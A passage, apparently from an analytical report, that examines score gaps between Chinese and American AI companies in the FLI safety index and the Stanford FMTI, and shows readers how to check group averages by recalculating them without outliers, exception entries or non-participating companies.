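| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap almost disappears in Current Harms, the domain based most on test results and recorded incidents. It is much larger in the four domains where companies earn credit mainly by publishing policies, frameworks and evaluations. One would expect this pattern if Chinese companies do more safety work than they disclose.

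However, the gap is small partly because reviewers lowered the Current Harms grades of several American companies over lawsuits and scandals involving their products. xAI's F in that domain also pulls down an average of only five companies.

Chinese law does not fully excuse the low grades in Risk Assessment either. According to FLI's appendix, China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers frontier AI risks or sets out how companies should assess them, so a Chinese developer that publishes no tests for dangerous capabilities cannot point to a legal requirement that serves the same purpose. It may have run tests privately, but the public has no way to know.

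The contrast in the original caveat has also weakened since California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws. FLI gave its reviewers summaries of all three laws for the July 2026 edition. Frameworks are becoming a legal requirement for American companies too, so credit for publishing one no longer always rewards a voluntary act.

### Checks a reader can make

Readers can repeat most of these calculations from the published scores. When an average changes, the most useful check is to recalculate it using only the companies in both editions. Publishers sometimes report this recalculated average, as the FMTI team did in 2024. Individual changes are also worth checking because one or two companies can account for most of a fall, as xAI and DeepSeek did in July 2026.

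A comparison between countries or types of company can depend on a single company, so it helps to count the companies in each group and recalculate the averages without the most extreme one. Stanford CRFM reports that American companies score higher on average in the 2025 FMTI than companies from elsewhere. The nine American companies average 43.0 and the other four average 35.5. Without IBM, the American average drops to 36.5, and the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.0.

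Leaving out two companies also weakens the finding that developers of open-weight models are more transparent. The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight others about 35, but without IBM and AI21 Labs the open-weight average falls to 30. Wan and colleagues point out this split among the open-weight developers.

Group averages can also reflect who agreed to take part. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points in the 2025 FMTI, against 29 for the other nine. All four wrote their own reports, so the average covers only business-focused companies that were willing to be rated, which may be more open than those that were not.

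Readers can also recalculate the results without the companies that the publisher included as exceptions. Without Meta in December 2025, and without DeepSeek and Mistral in July 2026, FLI's average would have fallen from 1.62 to 1.52, about a third as much as the published average fell. This assumes that every other company qualified through its models, which FLI does not confirm in its account of the July edition. The exceptions may still belong in the index, but a conclusion that holds only when they are included needs other support.

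Finally, readers can check whether rating the eligible companies that were left out would have changed the result. Wan and colleagues contacted ten companies that they did not rate in 2025. Those ten would have needed to average about 80 points to bring the overall average back to its 2024 level. Among the rated companies, only IBM scored that high, so leaving out the ten is unlikely to explain the low 2025 average. For FLI, the obvious companies to add are Moonshot AI and Xiaomi. If both had scored 0.74, the average for the three Chinese companies already rated, the overall July 2026 average would have fallen from 1.27 to 1.18.
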